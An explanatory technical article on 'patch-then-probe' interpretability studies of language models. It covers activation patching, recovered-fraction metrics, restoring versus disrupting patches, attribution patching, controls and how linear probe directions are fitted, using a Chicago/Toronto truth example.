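# Patch-then-probe: finding the hidden states that matter by activation patching, then training probes inside them

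## What a patch-then-probe study is

A patch-then-probe study is a method for finding out where and how a language model represents some property of a text, such as whether a statement is true or a noun is plural. The researcher first uses activation patching, which swaps internal vectors between two runs of the model, to narrow hundreds of candidate vectors down to the few that affect its answer. The researcher then trains a probe, a simple classifier, on those few vectors to find out what they encode. A final experiment checks whether the model relies on what the probe found. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

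### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. The model uses the last token's hidden state after the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token.

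In a transformer, the design of nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives; each adds its output to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the hidden state at token *i* after layer *ℓ* as

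h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where *a* is the contribution of attention and *m* that of the MLP. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll the same sum back to the first layer: a hidden state at any depth equals the token's initial vector plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added since. Information that an early layer wrote can therefore still sit in the stream many layers later, whether or not any later layer makes use of it. And because attention looks only backwards, the hidden states over a full stop can gather up the meaning of the whole sentence, while those over its opening words cannot depend on how the sentence ends.

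*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), a study of how language models represent truth and falsehood, uses a prompt that includes the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada." If each word is one token and the full stop another, the statement has eight tokens. LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 40 layers, computes 8 × 40 = 320 hidden states for it, not counting the eight initial vectors. Each hidden state has 5,120 numbers, according to the paper's interactive web page, so this short statement produces more than 1.6 million numbers. The full prompt has two other statements before this one and is about forty tokens long, so it produces more than 1,500 hidden states.

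### What a probe's accuracy shows

No one can tell by looking at the 5,120 numbers in a hidden state whether they encode a country, a grammatical tense or a truth value, so researchers train a probe to find out. They run the model on many texts, save the hidden state at a chosen position and layer for each, label each text with the property of interest, and fit a classifier that predicts the label from the hidden state. A linear probe, the usual choice, multiplies each of the 5,120 numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and predicts "true" if the total passes a threshold. Its weights make up a direction in the space of hidden states, with true statements towards one end and false ones towards the other. The model does not change while the probe trains. If the probe labels new texts correctly, the property is decodable from that hidden state.

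Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared linear probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. When they probed ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probe's error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last block of layers. A layer can lose information about the photograph but cannot add any, so the error fell because later layers held the information in a form that a weighted sum could pick out more easily. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a lion in the savannah. The bytes of the image file, printed as code, contain everything the picture does, but a person in danger could recognize the lion only from the picture.

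A linear probe measures how accessible a property is, but its score needs a baseline, because a probe can do well even on a network that has learned nothing. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that untrained layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

### Present in the model, or used by it

A larger problem, even with a sound baseline, is that a high probe score shows that a hidden state contains information about a property, but not whether the model uses that information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the technique, attributes this to the experimental setup. Researchers train the model on one task and the probe on another, and the probe's score never involves the model's own output.

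*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested whether a probe could find a property that a model had no use for. The researchers trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. They then probed the encoders for tense on a separate, balanced set of sentences, where guessing would score 50%. For one encoder the probe reached 82.8%, against 82.9% for the same encoder trained on an equal amount of ordinary, mixed-tense data. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. When random word vectors were used instead, accuracy dropped to about 61%, which is still above chance. These were older architectures, and the experiment did not cover transformers. But the residual stream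 tends to carry everything forward, so it gives no reason to expect transformers to discard more unused information. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises a later experiment by Elazar and colleagues (2021), who deleted a property from a model's representations and measured how much the model's performance changed. According to that summary, they concluded that a probe's accuracy does not track how much the property matters to the task.

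Activation patching supplies the causal evidence that a probe lacks. The researcher runs a model on two prompts that differ in the property, copies one hidden state from the first run (the clean run) into the second (the corrupted run), and lets the second run finish. If its answer moves towards the clean run's answer, the hidden state at that location affects the model's behaviour. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the purpose as localisation, which means finding the parts of a model responsible for a given function.

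Patching locates the hidden states that affect the answer, but it doesn't identify what information they carry. The swap replaces all 5,120 numbers at once, including everything that distinguishes the two runs at that point. Suppose the clean prompt has "Toronto" where the corrupted one has "Chicago". Depending on its position, a hidden state from the Toronto run may carry the name of the city, the country the city is in, the fact that the statement is true, or the word that the model is about to output. Swapping in any of these would push the answer from FALSE towards TRUE. Marks and Tegmark found influential hidden states over the city's name, at the end of the statement and at the end of the prompt. They suggest that each carries different information, but they could not have worked out which carries what from the size of the effect. *Patchscopes* (2024), which uses patching to translate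 hidden states into ordinary language, calls it "myopic" to use the technique for localisation alone.

Patching finds hidden states that affect the model's answer, but it doesn't identify what information in them matters. A probe can identify information in a hidden state but can't establish that it matters, so it helps a good deal to train the probe inside the states that patching has selected. Even then, a probe may decode truth from a hidden state that affects the answer while the model relies on some other part of the same vector, since 5,120 numbers leave plenty of room for both. A complete study therefore has a third step.

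### The three steps on one example

Marks and Tegmark's prompt starts with two labeled statements, one that Tokyo is in Japan (TRUE) and one that Hanoi is in Poland (FALSE). The Chicago statement comes next, and the prompt ends where its label would go. A model that has learned where Chicago is will continue with FALSE.

The patching step needs a second prompt, identical to this one except that Toronto replaces Chicago, which makes the last statement true. The researcher runs the model on the Toronto prompt and stores every hidden state. The researcher then runs the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing a single hidden state with its Toronto counterpart, and records how far the answer shifts from FALSE towards TRUE. The selected states are those that cause a large shift when replaced. In this example, they include the hidden states at the statement's last word and full stop. By these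 positions the model has processed the whole statement, so a natural hypothesis, not yet tested, is that these hidden states encode whether the statement is true.

For the probing step, the researcher moves from the Chicago sentence to a large set of true and false statements about cities and countries. The researcher takes the hidden state at the full stop of each statement and trains a linear probe on these states to separate true statements from false ones. If the probe also works on new city statements, then truth, or something correlated with truth in statements about cities, can be decoded from that hidden state. To narrow down the alternatives, Marks and Tegmark also tested their probes on statements about other topics, such as the meanings of Spanish words.

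The intervention step returns to the model's behaviour. The probe has supplied a direction that runs from false to true. The researcher runs the Chicago prompt once more and adds a vector along that direction to the selected states, just long enough to turn an average false statement into an average true one by the probe's reckoning. No Toronto run takes part this time. Apart from the shift along one line, the hidden states remain those of a sentence about Chicago. If the model now answers TRUE, the direction is one that its computation responds to, and the claim that these states encode truth has causal support of its own. If it goes on answering FALSE, the probe may have found something that is decodable there and idle, or the model may have a second route to the same answer. (Marks and Tegmark carried out this step on statements about Spanish vocabulary; the city sentence serves here to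 keep all three steps on one example.)

Barez and colleagues recommend using probes first, because they take little compute, to generate hypotheses that causal experiments then test. A patch-then-probe study also ends with a causal test, but it begins with another causal experiment, activation patching. Because the residual stream carries information forward, a probe may succeed at many of the 320 hidden states in a short sentence, and its accuracy is not a good reason to prefer one of them. To test a probe's direction by intervention, the researcher must choose a layer and a token, and Barez and colleagues warn that this choice can itself confound the result. Patching first gives the researcher a reason for the choice that does not depend on the probe.

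### Where the method came from

Activation patching and probing developed separately. Belinkov traces probing classifiers to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors, and notes that Alain and Bengio, who called their classifiers "probes", introduced the same idea in computer vision at about the same time. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers found that probes could decode many properties from language models, from parts of speech to sentence length, but doubts also grew about what these results meant.

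Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) addressed one of those doubts, that probes yield only correlations, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They borrowed a technique from statistics that separates the direct effect of a treatment from the effect that passes through an intermediate variable. In the standard example, a drug affects patients' health directly, but it also gives them headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches affects their health too. In a language model, the change of input corresponds to the drug, and a single neuron or attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) corresponds to the aspirin. They used the technique to study gender bias. In their worked example, the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1% after "The nurse said that". Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed these to 2.4% and 31.5%. To measure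 how much of this change passed through a given component, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and set only that component to the value it would have had with "man". Relatively few components carried much of the effect.

Meng and colleagues applied the same reasoning to whole hidden states, in a procedure they called causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, factual prompts such as one about the location of the Space Needle, and obscured the subject by adding random noise to its initial vectors. Then they restored one hidden state at a time to its original value. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, over the last token of the subject, raised it by 8.7 points. Meng and colleagues had expected influential states just before the answer, but the cluster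 of influential states in the middle layers, over the subject, was a new finding.

Marks and Tegmark combined patching and probing in 2023. By then, several groups had trained probes to detect truth in language models, but critics had shown that some of these probes failed on statements as simple as ones containing "not", which suggested that they were detecting something that only correlates with truth. Marks and Tegmark took the patching step from Vig and Meng, but swapped a word instead of adding noise, and used it to choose which hidden states to probe. Later work has combined the two techniques in other ways. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) applied both to models trained to keep track of shuffled objects, and found that patching and probing always identified the same one of two strategies in a given model. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions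 for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching a given hidden state will succeed.

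## How activation patching picks out a few hidden states

Activation patching scores every hidden state in a prompt by how far the model's answer moves when that hidden state alone changes. The hidden states a researcher then selects for probing depend on how they build the prompts, measure the answer and set the cut-off score.

### From two prompts to a grid of scores

The two prompts should differ in one respect, because patching can trace only what differs between them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Pairing it with the same sentence in Italian locates the hidden states that carry the language of the text, while pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates those that carry information about the landmark. Neither pair will reveal the parts of the model that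 recognise a statement about a place, since the model uses them equally for both prompts in each pair.

The prompts must also have the same number of tokens, so that every hidden state has a counterpart in the other run. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, also requires that the model answer both prompts correctly and that the two answers differ. The Toronto and Chicago prompts meet all of these conditions if each city's name is a single token and the model locates both cities correctly.

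The researcher then copies one hidden state at a time from the clean run into the corrupted run. After each swap, the model recomputes everything that follows, so the change can spread to later layers at the same position and, through attention, to later positions. The researcher records the new output, restores the original hidden state and moves on to the next one. A single patch is seldom informative. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for people outside the field, notes that researchers instead sweep over layers, positions and prompt pairs.

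For the eight-token Chicago statement, a full sweep takes 320 patched runs per prompt pair. The researcher can predict that swapping the hidden states over "The city of" will change nothing, because they come before the changed word and so are identical in both runs. That leaves 200 hidden states from the city's name onwards, plus those over any tokens that follow the statement.

### The recovered fraction

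Researchers usually measure the output with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. The logit difference is the score of the clean prompt's answer minus the score of the corrupted prompt's answer, which here means TRUE minus FALSE. Its size varies from one prompt pair to another, so Zhang and Nanda divide the effect of a patch by the whole gap between the two runs:

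recovered fraction = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is +2 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, a gap of 4. If patching one hidden state raises the corrupted run's difference to +1, the recovered fraction is (1 + 2) / 4 = 0.75. If patching another raises it only to −1.6, the fraction is (−1.6 + 2) / 4 = 0.10. The first patch changes the model's answer, because TRUE now outscores FALSE. The second leaves the answer at FALSE but slightly reduces its lead over TRUE, an effect that would be lost if we recorded only whether the answer changed.

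The fraction can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A negative value means the patch pushed the answer further towards FALSE, and a value above 1 means it overshot the clean run. The formula becomes unreliable when the model barely distinguishes the two prompts, because the denominator is then close to zero and a small fluctuation can produce a very large fraction. This is one reason to keep only pairs that the model answers correctly.

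### Restoring a behaviour and disrupting it

The procedure so far restores a behaviour by putting clean hidden states into a corrupted run. A researcher can also disrupt the behaviour by putting corrupted hidden states into a clean run, then measure how much of the clean answer disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda describe restoring as a test of whether a hidden state is sufficient for the behaviour, and disrupting as a test of whether it is necessary. The two tests can give opposite results, as two toy models show.

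In the first toy model, hidden states A and B hold copies of the same signal. A later layer produces a logit difference of +2 if either copy is present and −2 if both are missing. In the second, A and B hold different signals, and the later layer produces +2 only if both are present. In both models, A and B hold their signals in the clean run but not in the corrupted run. A and B are interchangeable, so results for A alone also hold for B alone.

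| Patch | Two redundant copies | Two signals needed jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A alone | rises to +2, fraction 1 | stays at −2, fraction 0 |
| Restore A and B | rises to +2, fraction 1 | rises to +2, fraction 1 |
| Disrupt A alone | stays at +2, nothing lost | falls to −2, everything lost |
| Disrupt A and B | falls to −2, everything lost | falls to −2, everything lost |

When hidden states A and B hold redundant copies, disrupting one at a time misses both, because the remaining copy is enough. When the model needs both signals, restoring one at a time misses both, because the other is still absent. A researcher who ran only the wrong test would conclude that neither hidden state mattered. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves the same pattern for circuits built from such parts and adds a third case, in which the model sums the two contributions and either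 test finds both.

Redundancy is common enough in real models to distort results. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads, which are largely inactive until a researcher disrupts the head that normally does the same job. In one set of experiments, the backups made up for about 70% of what was lost, so only the remaining 30% was visible and the original head looked much less important than it was. More generally, *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) reports that in a simplified single-block model, how well patching a component restores a behaviour depends on one quantity, and how much damage removing it causes depends on another, largely unrelated one, so neither result predicts the other.

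Comparing the two tests helps a researcher decide which hidden states to patch together. If disrupting a hidden state destroys the behaviour but restoring it has no effect, it probably works only together with others, and the first candidates are the hidden states that gave the same results. If restoring any one of several hidden states recovers the behaviour but disrupting any one of them has no effect, they are probably redundant, and the researcher should disrupt them as a group. Trying every combination is rarely practical, since 200 hidden states already form 19,900 pairs. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), which studies prompts that override a word's usual meaning, patched three positions at once and recovered roughly the whole effect or more in every model tested. Single-position patches can fail outright, as they have in work on in-context learning.

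Neither prompt in the Toronto and Chicago pair is damaged, so calling one of them clean is a convention. Copying hidden states from Toronto to Chicago tests which states are sufficient to produce TRUE, while copying them from Chicago to Toronto tests which are necessary to keep it. Running the sweep in both directions takes twice as much compute and covers both toy cases.

### Reading a set off the grid

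The recovered fractions form a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each token. Replacing Chicago's initial vector with Toronto's, before the first layer, turns one prompt into the other, so the recovered fraction there must be exactly 1. It must also be exactly 1 for the last token's hidden state after the final layer, because the model computes its answer from that vector alone. A high fraction over the city's name in the early layers therefore mostly reflects the changed word itself, and a high fraction at the end of the prompt in the late layers mostly reflects an answer the model has already computed.

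Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a late patch carries the results of all the clean computation that fed into it. They imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output restores the whole behaviour even though the head's output stays corrupted. A high score at some layer therefore means that the relevant information is present there, but the model may have computed it much earlier.

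Wiegreffe and colleagues gave Olmo 7B Instruct, a model with 32 layers, simple questions such as the colour of corn, with four answers labelled A to D. The two prompts in each pair contained the same question, but the correct answer had a different letter. They patched the hidden state at the last token, one layer at a time. Patching before layer 24 did not change the predicted letter, but patching at layer 24 or later layers did, which suggests that the later layers carried the choice forward. Layer 24 was also the main layer on HellaSwag, a much harder benchmark about everyday situations.

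A researcher needs a threshold to select states from the grid. In the worked example, a minimum recovered fraction of 0.5 would keep the first hidden state and drop the second. Zhang and Nanda, who patched attention heads, counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. This rule adapts to the noise in the grid, but a few very large effects can raise the threshold enough to exclude moderate ones. Any choice of threshold is partly arbitrary, and a set of states chosen from only a few prompt pairs may change when the researcher tests a few more.

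High scores tend to come in groups. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so hidden states at neighbouring layers of one position contain much the same information, and patching them has similar effects. Ten high scores in a column are more likely to reflect one piece of information passing through that position than ten separate findings, so a researcher can probe just a layer or two within the group. The group ends where later layers at that position no longer affect the answer, usually because attention has already moved the information to another token. The three places where Marks and Tegmark found influential hidden states fit this pattern.

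Some researchers patch several neighbouring layers at once to get a clearer signal. Zhang and Nanda compared this with adding up the effects of patching each layer separately, for MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL. Patching jointly raised the highest effect by factors of 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. The layers in a window may do something together that none does alone, so a researcher can credit the result only to the whole window, not to its middle layer. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

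### How the measure and the corruption change the result

Much of the evidence on how to patch comes from attention heads and MLPs, whose outputs are single terms in the sum that makes up a hidden state. The choice of measure matters just as much for whole hidden states. Suppose the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE sum to 1. Logit differences of −2, −1.6, +1 and +2 then correspond to probabilities for TRUE of about 12%, 17%, 73% and 88%. Measured in probabilities instead of logit differences, the stronger patch in the earlier example recovers 0.80 instead of 0.75, and the weaker one 0.06 instead of 0.10, so the gap between the strong and weak hidden states widens even though the model is the same.

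Measuring patching effects by probability can distort them greatly. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. On factual prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower, Zhang and Nanda compared the effects at the subject's last token with those at its middle tokens. The last token's effects were 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference. A researcher using probability would have had a much stronger reason to look only at the last token.

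Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda studied GPT-2 small on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". One attention head was known to lower the score of the right name. But the probability of "Mary" in the corrupted run averaged only 0.03, so patching could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. The head's effect of −0.022 was too small to meet the detection threshold. The head was detected when they used the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

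The logit difference is the preferred metric in both papers, but according to Heimersheim and Nanda, it can make a patch that merely damages the model look like a success, because the damage makes the model less sure of the corrupted answer. In the worked example, damage that made the two logits equal would move the logit difference from −2 to 0, giving a recovered fraction of 0.5 even though the patch had supplied no information about Toronto. Checking the two logits separately guards against this, since a real recovery should raise the logit of TRUE as well as lower that of FALSE.

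The method of corruption matters at least as much. Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP part of Meng and colleagues' study in GPT-2 XL, once with random noise and once with swapped words. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that was barely visible with swapped words. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps. They do not claim that the noise results are wrong, and swapping gave clearer results in some arithmetic tasks.

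Zhang and Nanda have tentative evidence that noise disrupts more than the information it is meant to remove. In GPT-2 small, a few attention heads copy the right name to the output, and on ordinary prompts they gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. After a swap that made "John" the right answer, they attended to "John" in the same way. After noise, they split their attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the heads that influence where they attend recovered the full logit difference after a swap (1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swaps wherever a suitable replacement word exists, though they tested no model larger than 6 billion parameters.

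Even with swaps, the choice of which word to change affects what a researcher finds. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three heads that copy names when they changed the second "John". When they changed the two names in the opening clause instead, almost every version of the method found all three. They suggest trying several choices of word.

### Estimating effects with gradients

A sweep of 320 hidden states over 100 prompt pairs takes 32,000 patched runs, which is affordable when the prompts are short. It becomes impractical for someone who wants to test individual neurons, since a large model can have tens of thousands in each layer. Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates all the effects from one backward pass through the model. This pass computes a gradient, which gives the rate at which the output would change if each internal number changed very slightly. If δ is the clean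 hidden state minus the corrupted one, the estimate is

effect ≈ gradient · δ

The researcher multiplies the rate at which the output changes with each number by the amount the patch would change that number, then adds up the results. This sum would be exact if the output changed linearly, but patches are rarely small, and the rate can change considerably over the course of a patch.

*AtP* (2024) describes two ways in which the shortcut misses important components. An attention head may attend so strongly to one token that a slight change makes no difference and the gradient is near zero, even though a full patch would redirect its attention. A component may also have large positive and negative effects that almost cancel out, which makes the estimate unreliable. The paper's improved version recomputes attention exactly and drops parts of the backward pass to reduce the cancellation.

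Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the layers that come after the patched component. They correct for it with a second term:

effect ≈ gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here H is the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes along the path from the corrupted to the clean value. For large patches, they divide this path into several steps and apply the correction at each. The table gives the error on the five most influential attention heads, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" is the task with John and Mary, and "facts" is factual recall.

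| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The correction works well for names in most models, but in Pythia-410M a single step more than doubled the error. On factual recall, errors were still between 32% and 64% after five steps in all five models tested. Zhang and Wang corrupted those prompts with a random word, so a closely matched pair might give smaller errors. Errors of this size can change which components a researcher selects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction raised it only to 12th.

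Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, run a small number of exact patches, measure how far off the estimates were, and use those errors to adjust the remaining estimates. They do this because the errors follow a pattern. Many errors within a prompt have the same sign, and the same components tend to go wrong in the same way across prompts. In one test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error. On single prompts, the adjustment lowered the error by up to 26% compared with spending the same computing time on exact patches of the components that looked most important. For effects averaged over many factual prompts, it cut the error by 75% to 79% compared with the uncorrected averages.

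Researchers had also expected attribution patching to improve without layer normalisation, a step that rescales each vector before the next part of the model uses it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed this step from GPT-2 models by further training, but the estimates did not become significantly more accurate. In a patch-then-probe study, researchers can at best use gradients to shortlist hidden states, which they then patch exactly.

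### Controls

A high recovered fraction is clear evidence only when compared with the results of patches that should fail. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a study of how models represent a user's expertise, used three controls. The first patched the same layer where the experimenters measured the effect. This should give a fraction of 1, and the average was 1.01. The second patched a conversation with its own hidden states, which should change nothing. The third replaced the real difference between two conversations with a random vector of the same length. If the random vector moves the answer as far as the real difference does, the model is responding to the disturbance rather than to the information in the patch.

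When a researcher selects several components to patch, patching an equal number of random ones provides a useful comparison. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) studied patterns of three arbitrary words in which the third repeats either the first or the second. With no examples in the prompt, Gemma 2-2B followed the first pattern 1% of the time. Wessel selected 16 attention heads using a permutation test, which checks whether an effect is larger than chance would produce. Copying in these heads' outputs from a prompt with ten examples raised the rate to 56%, while copying in the outputs of random heads left it below 1%.

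Another control changes the donor, the prompt that supplies the patch. Wessel took the patch from prompts that followed the same rule but used entirely different words. For one group of heads in Llama 3.1-8B, with one example in the prompt, accuracy on the first rule reached 83% with either donor. The donor with different words had only 69% of the matched donor's effect in Gemma 2-2B, and 52% in Qwen 3-4B. Those heads seem to pass on the rule in all three models, and in Gemma and Qwen they also seem to pass on something tied to the particular words. But *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* took all three hidden states from a different test item, and the average recovered fraction was negative in every model, so whatever the patch carried was specific to the item.

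### What an effect leaves open

Changing the donor narrows down what a hidden state contains. Suppose a researcher takes the hidden state over the full stop of "The city of Rome is in Italy." and puts it at the same place in the Chicago prompt. If the answer still moves towards TRUE, neither Toronto nor Canada can be the reason. But the hidden state might carry the truth of the statement, the fact that the city and country often appear together, or just the output word TRUE. True statements about well-known cities tend to share all three, so more donors of the same kind will not separate them.

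In the later layers, a patch can score high because it copies the end of the computation. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), patches from layer 51 onwards made the model give the donor's answer without transferring the hidden variable that the experimenters were trying to move. A low score is just as ambiguous, since the hidden state may lack the information, hold a redundant copy of it, or hold it where no later layer reads it.

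## Training a probe inside the selected states

Patching leaves a few hidden states that affect the model's answer, and several guesses about what information each one carries. Before training a probe to test those guesses, the researcher must choose which states to read, where to get the labels, which prompts to run and how to fit the probe. The fitting method can determine whether the probe's direction is useful for an intervention.

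### Choosing the state, the labels and the prompts

Three places have high scores in the Chicago example. The city's name comes too early for its hidden states to reflect whether the statement is true, and the end of the prompt comes too late. When Marks and Tegmark converted the hidden states there directly into next-token scores, the top tokens were words like "true" and "TRUE".

That leaves the hidden states at the end of the statement, which they read at the last influential layer, layer 15 in LLaMA-2-13B. They used the full stop rather than the last word because hidden states at the last word sometimes grouped by the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" grouped together whether they were true or false. Their plots looked much the same from the early-middle to the late-middle layers, so the exact layer mattered little.

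Labels can come from the facts or from the model's answers, and the two differ wherever the model is wrong. Suppose the model answers wrongly on 100 of 1,000 statements. A probe that reads the model's judgement perfectly scores 90% against the facts and 100% against the model's answers. A probe that reads something else correlated with truth might also score 90% against the facts, and the two probes can be distinguished only on the 100 statements the model got wrong. Marks and Tegmark labelled by the facts and used statements simple enough that the models would rarely be wrong.

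Some properties exist only in relation to the model, so the labels have to come from its behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, wanted a direction for "unknown". They had each model answer every question six times and labelled the question by whether any answer was correct. They point out that this label describes which answers the model can reach under that sampling procedure, which is not quite the same as what it knows. Such labels make it easier to mistake the upcoming output word for the property, so they read the hidden state before the model produced any answer. A researcher can also use the result of patching a hidden state as its label, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* does.

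The probing prompts can differ from the patching prompts. For probing, Marks and Tegmark dropped the two labelled examples and the closing "This statement is:" and ran each statement alone, so that nothing primed the model to consider truth. Only removing the examples could change the hidden state at the full stop, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Removing them makes a positive result more general, because the probe then finds truth without the model being asked about it. It also assumes that the full stop, which patching selected with the examples present, plays the same role without them. Training a second probe with the examples restored and comparing the two probes' directions would test that assumption.

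### Three formulas for a direction

Logistic regression is the most common way to fit a linear probe. It turns a hidden state *h* into a probability that the statement is true,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where *w* is the list of weights and *b* sets the threshold. With *y* = 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, training chooses *w* and *b* to minimise

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], summed over all statements, + λ‖w‖²

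The first part penalises confident mistakes. The second, which is optional, penalises large weights, with λ setting how strongly.

The difference-of-means direction needs no training. The researcher averages the hidden states of the true statements and of the false ones, and subtracts:

d = μ₁ − μ₀

This ignores how the hidden states vary within each class. The covariance-corrected form takes that variation into account,

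w = C⁻¹d

where *C* is the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much the hidden states of one class spread along each direction and how their numbers vary together. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions with a lot of spread. Statisticians know this as linear discriminant analysis.

Marks and Tegmark prove that the covariance-corrected form coincides with logistic regression when both classes follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same covariance *C* and there is unlimited data. The log of the odds that *h* comes from a true statement is the difference between two quadratic expressions in *h*. If the classes share *C*, the quadratic terms cancel, which leaves dᵀC⁻¹h plus a constant. Logistic regression fits this same form, with w = C⁻¹d. If the classes have different covariances, the quadratic terms remain and the two methods can disagree.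 They can also disagree on small samples that a straight boundary separates perfectly, because as the penalty shrinks, logistic regression tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the nearest members of the two classes.

### A case in two dimensions

Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of 5,120. True statements average (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), so the difference of means points along the first axis. Within each class, the hidden states also vary with some unrelated feature, such as how famous the city is, along the direction f = (0.6, 0.8). The within-class covariance is

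C = I + 3ff′ = [2.08, 1.44; 1.44, 2.92]

This gives a variance of 4 along *f* and 1 at right angles to it. The inverse of the covariance matrix is [0.73, −0.36; −0.36, 0.52], so the covariance-corrected direction is proportional to (0.73, −0.36), about 26 degrees from the difference of means.

With a threshold halfway between the class means, accuracy depends on how far apart the means are along the probe's direction, relative to the spread within each class. The middle row of the table shows the result of adding 2.5 to each diagonal entry of *C* before inverting it, which has the same effect as a penalty on the weights.

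| Direction | Angle from difference of means | Distance between class means | Standard deviation within a class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0° | 2.00 | 1.44 | 76% |
| Covariance-corrected, with penalty | 15° | 1.93 | 1.19 | 79% |
| Covariance-corrected | 26° | 1.79 | 1.05 | 80% |

Tilting the direction brings the class means slightly closer together but reduces the spread much more, so the probe makes fewer mistakes. We can write the tilted direction as

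(0.73, −0.36) = (1, 0) − 0.45 f

A famous city raises the first number for reasons unrelated to truth, and the −0.45 f term subtracts an estimate of that effect. This correction helps when reading a hidden state, but adding the probe's vector to a hidden state changes fame as well as truth. Suppose a researcher scales the vector so that adding it raises the probe's score for an average false statement to that of an average true one. The scaled vector is (1.61, −0.79), whereas the real difference between the averages is (2, 0). If later layers respond only to the first number, the intervention has 80% of the intended effect. It also lowers fame by about one unit.

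In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) described the same problem in brain imaging. A decoder can give a large weight to a measurement channel that contains only noise, because it can use that noise to cancel noise in other channels. Haufe and colleagues distinguish the filter, the weights that best extract a signal, from the pattern, which is how the signal appears in the data. Multiplying the filter by the full covariance of the data recovers the pattern. In our example, this turns (0.73, −0.36) into (1.73, 0), which points along the difference of means.

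The geometry doesn't guarantee that the difference of means will work better in a model. Later layers may correct for fame the same way the classifier does, and then the tilted vector would have its full intended effect. The difference of means also includes everything that differs on average between the two classes, so if the true statements in the dataset happened to concern more famous cities, fame would become part of the supposed truth direction.

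### What happens in real models

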